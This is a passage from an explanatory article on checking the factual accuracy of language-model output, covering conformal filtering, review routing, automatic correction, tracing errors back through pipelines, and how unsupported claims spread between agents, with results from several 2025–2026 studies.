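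The filter can miss its target when new claims don't resemble those in the calibration set. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) calibrated the filter on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from a small Qwen model. The share of error-free answers could fall below the target, most clearly on maths problems. Some scoring methods still met the target, but they kept far fewer correct claims and did not meet it consistently with other models.

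Chen and colleagues also replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the correct claims in test answers with plausible false ones. Reliability fell sharply as the share rose. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set restored reliability but left many more answers empty. The scores could not separate the planted claims from the correct ones, so the filter could meet the target only by deleting both.

Chen and colleagues found that a small entailment model matched or beat language models at scoring claims. They report that it reduced computation more than 100-fold. Their estimates for a single call imply a reduction of about 29-fold compared with gpt-oss-20b, so the larger figure may include repeated calls.

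Noh and colleagues calibrated MACI on easy medical questions and tested it on hard ones. The target was for 90% of answers to be free of errors, but only 82% to 88% were, depending on which of the three risk groups they were in. When they resampled the calibration questions to look more like the test questions, the range rose to 89% to 94%. This resampling requires a sample of the new questions but no new labels.

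*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) tested a filter from 2025 called Conformal-RAG on answers that drew on several rounds of searching. The tests used two models and three sets of 60 questions, with half of each set used for calibration. With a 95% target, 95.8% to 97.2% of answers had no unsupported claims, compared with 55.6% to 76.0% before filtering. But the filter kept only 4% to 31% of the claims and left 49% to 90% of the answers empty.

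Empty answers accounted for most of the apparent reliability. For GPT-4o-mini on real search questions, the overall rate was 96.4%, but only 9.7% of the answers had any content. Just 72% of those were fully supported, despite the 95% target.

The small calibration set and a weak score help explain this. With 30 calibration documents, the 95% target calls for the threshold at position ⌈31 × 0.95⌉, or 30, which is the highest in the set, so the worst calibration document alone decided how much to delete. The score was weak because it measured how similar a claim was to the retrieved documents and how similar those were to the question, and a claim with the wrong number can be almost as similar to its source as the correct one. For GPT-4o-mini on the search questions, tightening the target from 80% to 95% lowered the supported share of surviving claims from 87% to 82%, so the highest-scoring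 claims were apparently no more reliable than the rest.

Anyone using conformal filtering should therefore ask for the share of claims kept and the error rate among non-empty answers, as well as the guarantee.

### Release, correct, drop or send to a person

Conformal filtering either keeps or drops each claim, but the proof doesn't require the dropped claims to be discarded. The system can release the claims above the threshold and send the rest to a reviewer, and the guarantee still applies to the claims released automatically.

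The verdict helps to choose among the routes. These are sensible choices for the five claims in the migraine summary:

| Claim | Verdict | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Patients on the drug had two fewer migraine days a month than patients on placebo. | supported | release |
| The trial enrolled 420 adults. | contradicted | correct to 240 |
| The hospital's researchers called the effect a breakthrough. | contradicted | send to a person |
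| Patients took the drug twice a day. | not enough information | drop |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia. | supported by the passage, contradicted by an encyclopedia | send to a person |

The misattributed opinion needs to go to a person because it can be corrected in two ways. An editor could change "breakthrough" to "modest" or attribute the opinion to the manufacturer instead of the researchers, and only someone who knows the purpose of the summary can choose.

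Dropping the dose is safe only because the program has read the whole passage. If the program searched the web or a long record instead, it may have missed the evidence, so the claim should go to a person.

The cost of mistakes matters too. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is false, *L* the cost of releasing a false claim, *B* the cost of dropping a correct one and *r* the cost of a review. On average, releasing the claim costs *pL*, dropping it costs (1 − *p*)*B*, and reviewing it costs *r* if the reviewer is always right. Suppose *L* is 20 times the cost of a review and *B* is 5 times. In units of one review, the earlier verifier gives these costs:

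| Claims | Release | Drop | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, 5% of all claims false | 5.9 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Not flagged, 5% of all claims false | 0.2 | 4.9 | 1 |
| Flagged, 40% of all claims false | 16.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Not flagged, 40% of all claims false | 2.6 | 4.4 | 1 |

When 5% of the claims are false, the best policy is to review the flagged claims and release the rest. At 40%, it is better to drop the flagged claims unread and have the reviewer check those that the verifier passed. For claims about drug doses, *L* may be so large that a person should check every one, whatever the verifier's verdict.

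Reviewers also make mistakes. The specialists in the DeepFact study missed between a quarter and a half of the planted errors. If a reviewer caught 60% of the 40 false claims in the first example, the other 16 would go back into the text, more than the 10 that the verifier missed.

### Correcting claims automatically

*CAAFC* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) describes a program that tries to correct false claims as well as detect them. It splits a text into atomic claims, names the primary sources that could settle each one, such as official records, and asks Google's AI search for dated evidence. A language model then labels each claim true, false or unverifiable. For a false claim, the program writes an explanation that identifies the error, gives a correction and links to the source.

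Another program, FinGrAct, scores the explanation out of 7. It gives up to 2 points for finding the errors, 2 for correcting them and 3 for working, relevant and supportive links. CAAFC revises any explanation that scores below 4.

CAAFC's verdicts were slightly more accurate than those of earlier systems when it used the evidence supplied in three existing datasets. It ran on Gemma 3 27B, a model small enough for a single graphics card.

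| Dataset | CAAFC | Best earlier result reported |
|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC (real-world claims) | 78.0% | 75.2% |
| CoverBench (complex claims) | 72.9% | 68.9% |
| FACTors (claims from fact-checkers) | 87.0% | 84.9% |

Eldifrawi and colleagues also report accuracies of 88%, 81% and 91.4% after removing claims on which three language models, given new evidence from Google, all contradicted the dataset's label. On AVeriTeC this removed 57 of the 500 claims. CAAFC had been right on 390, and 390 out of the remaining 443 is 88%, so deleting 57 claims that had counted as errors would account for the whole gain. Three people reviewed 100 of the claims removed from the three datasets and largely agreed that the new evidence was better. Some of the labels were probably outdated, but the accuracies from before the removal are the safer guide.

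One of the removed claims was true, but a program that acted on the models' verdict would have replaced it with a false one. The claim was that the US Surgeon General had previously said masks were not effective in preventing the public from catching the coronavirus, and it is labelled true in AVeriTeC. The new evidence described officials discouraging the public from buying masks in early 2020 and later reversing their advice, and all three models labelled the claim false. The later reversal does not change what the Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, had already said. He wrote on Twitter in February 2020 that masks were not effective for the general public.

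Most of CAAFC's explanations scored 6 or 7 on FinGrAct, but CAAFC also uses these scores to decide what to revise, which makes them less reassuring. FinGrAct's three criteria don't deduct points for new errors. An explanation can reach the passing score of 4 without correcting anything, by earning 3 points for its links and 1 for finding some of the errors. In a separate test on conversations, CAAFC and GPT-5.2 detected hallucinations about equally well (macro-F1 of 0.684 and 0.682), but the researchers had switched off the parts of CAAFC that write corrections.

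False alarms make automatic correction riskier. In the first example, a program that tried to correct all 135 flagged claims would be changing 95 that were already right. Suppose it repaired 35 of the 40 false claims but introduced errors into one in ten of the correct ones. There would then be about 25 false claims, half the original number: 10 that the verifier missed, 5 that the program failed to repair and about 10 new ones. The new errors might also be harder to notice, since they would come with an explanation and a link.

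It is safer to correct a claim only when the source contradicts it and a passage there gives the replacement. The program should then check the new claim against that passage, preferably with a different verifier, and keep the original wording so a person can undo the change.

### Tracing a claim back through a pipeline

Long documents often pass through several steps before a reader sees a result. For example, one model summarises each chapter, another combines the summaries, and a third answers the question. Checking the final answer can show that a claim is wrong without showing which step introduced it.

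*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents a program that works backwards from the final answer. The program first compares each claim with the texts a model used to write the answer. A language model selects relevant sentences by number, so it cannot invent a quotation, and then judges the claim "fully supported", "not fully supported" or "inconclusive". The program next checks the texts those were based on, and so on towards the source. It stops at the source or after a set number of consecutive "not fully supported" verdicts.

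Suppose a final answer states that the migraine trial enrolled 420 adults. If a section summary also gives 420 but the report it summarizes gives 240, the claim is supported by the summary but not by the report, so the error arose when a model wrote the summary.

Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and 560 claims from answers based on 1,479 news articles. The table compares VeriTrail with an ordinary search that retrieved the 15 most similar passages for each claim. All three versions used GPT-4o, and the figures exclude claims with inconclusive verdicts.

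| Method | Material | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stops after one negative verdict | books | 86.5% | 17.2% | 44.1% |
| VeriTrail, stops after three in a row | books | 70.8% | 3.6% | 75.6% |
| Ordinary search | books | 69.8% | 16.7% | 39.6% |
| VeriTrail, stops after one negative verdict | news | 89.8% | 23.8% | 55.1% |
| VeriTrail, stops after three in a row | news | 55.9% | 3.3% | 84.5% |
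| Ordinary search | news | 57.5% | 9.5% | 66.4% |

The stopping rule works like a threshold. Stopping after one negative verdict catches more errors, which suits a system that sends flagged claims to a person. Waiting for three gives the program more chances to find evidence it missed, which suits a system that drops claims automatically. On news, however, waiting for three misses more than 40% of the errors.

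VeriTrail missed some errors because it interpreted the evidence too loosely. For example, it accepted a claim that NATO and its member states had supplied weapons to Ukraine, although the evidence mentioned only the member states. It also rejected a supported claim about Nike's sales in North America, because it had selected the right sentence as evidence but not the heading that named the region.

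Most of the errors VeriTrail traced arose before the final step, which introduced about 32% of them in the book summaries and 22% in the news answers. A check that compared the final answer only with the notes behind it would have missed most of the earlier errors, because the notes already contained them. These shares come from a few dozen claims and vary between systems. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that assembled the report introduced most of the errors. Wherever errors arise, the last check should use the original source.

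### How unsupported claims spread between agents

An unsupported claim can also grow as models pass it on. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) took claims labeled "not enough information" in FEVER and passed each through a chain of five language-model agents. Each agent had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next, although none received any evidence. The models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

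In a second version, each agent also received a record of the claim's support status, source, evidence and history, and had to return the record with the claim. An entailment model compared the final text with the original claim. In the table, "unsupported additions" is the average share of statements in the final text that neither the original claim nor any evidence supported.

| Agents | Record attached | Same meaning after five steps | Unsupported additions |
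|---|---|---|---|
| Same model five times | no | 62.7% | 31.1% |
| Same model five times | yes | 97.0% | 2.1% |
| Five different models | no | 31.3% | 59.0% |
| Five different models | yes | 95.7% | 2.9% |

Without the record, the chain of five different models kept the meaning of fewer than a third of the claims. Most of the loss came at the fourth step, where Mistral 7B cut the share from 79% to 42%. Cao and Dou tested only one order of models, so the cause could be Mistral itself or its place in the chain.

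The record may not account for all of the improvement. Agents that received it also had to return the claim in a fixed format with a separate field for its text, which probably encouraged them to copy it. Researchers would need to test the same format without the information about support to separate the two effects.

Cao and Dou's system keeps a claim intact, along with any warning that it lacks support, so that a later agent or a person can act on the warning. It does not check whether the claim is true or block it. This can fail when a model has to copy the warning, as Mistral returned the complete record only 64.6% of the time. Storing the verdict in an ordinary database, with a number linking it to the claim, would be safer.

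A sensible pipeline would therefore check claims soon after extraction, while the relevant passage is still available, and store each verdict outside the models' text. It would check the claims again after any step that rewrites them, including automatic correction and merging filtered claims into prose.
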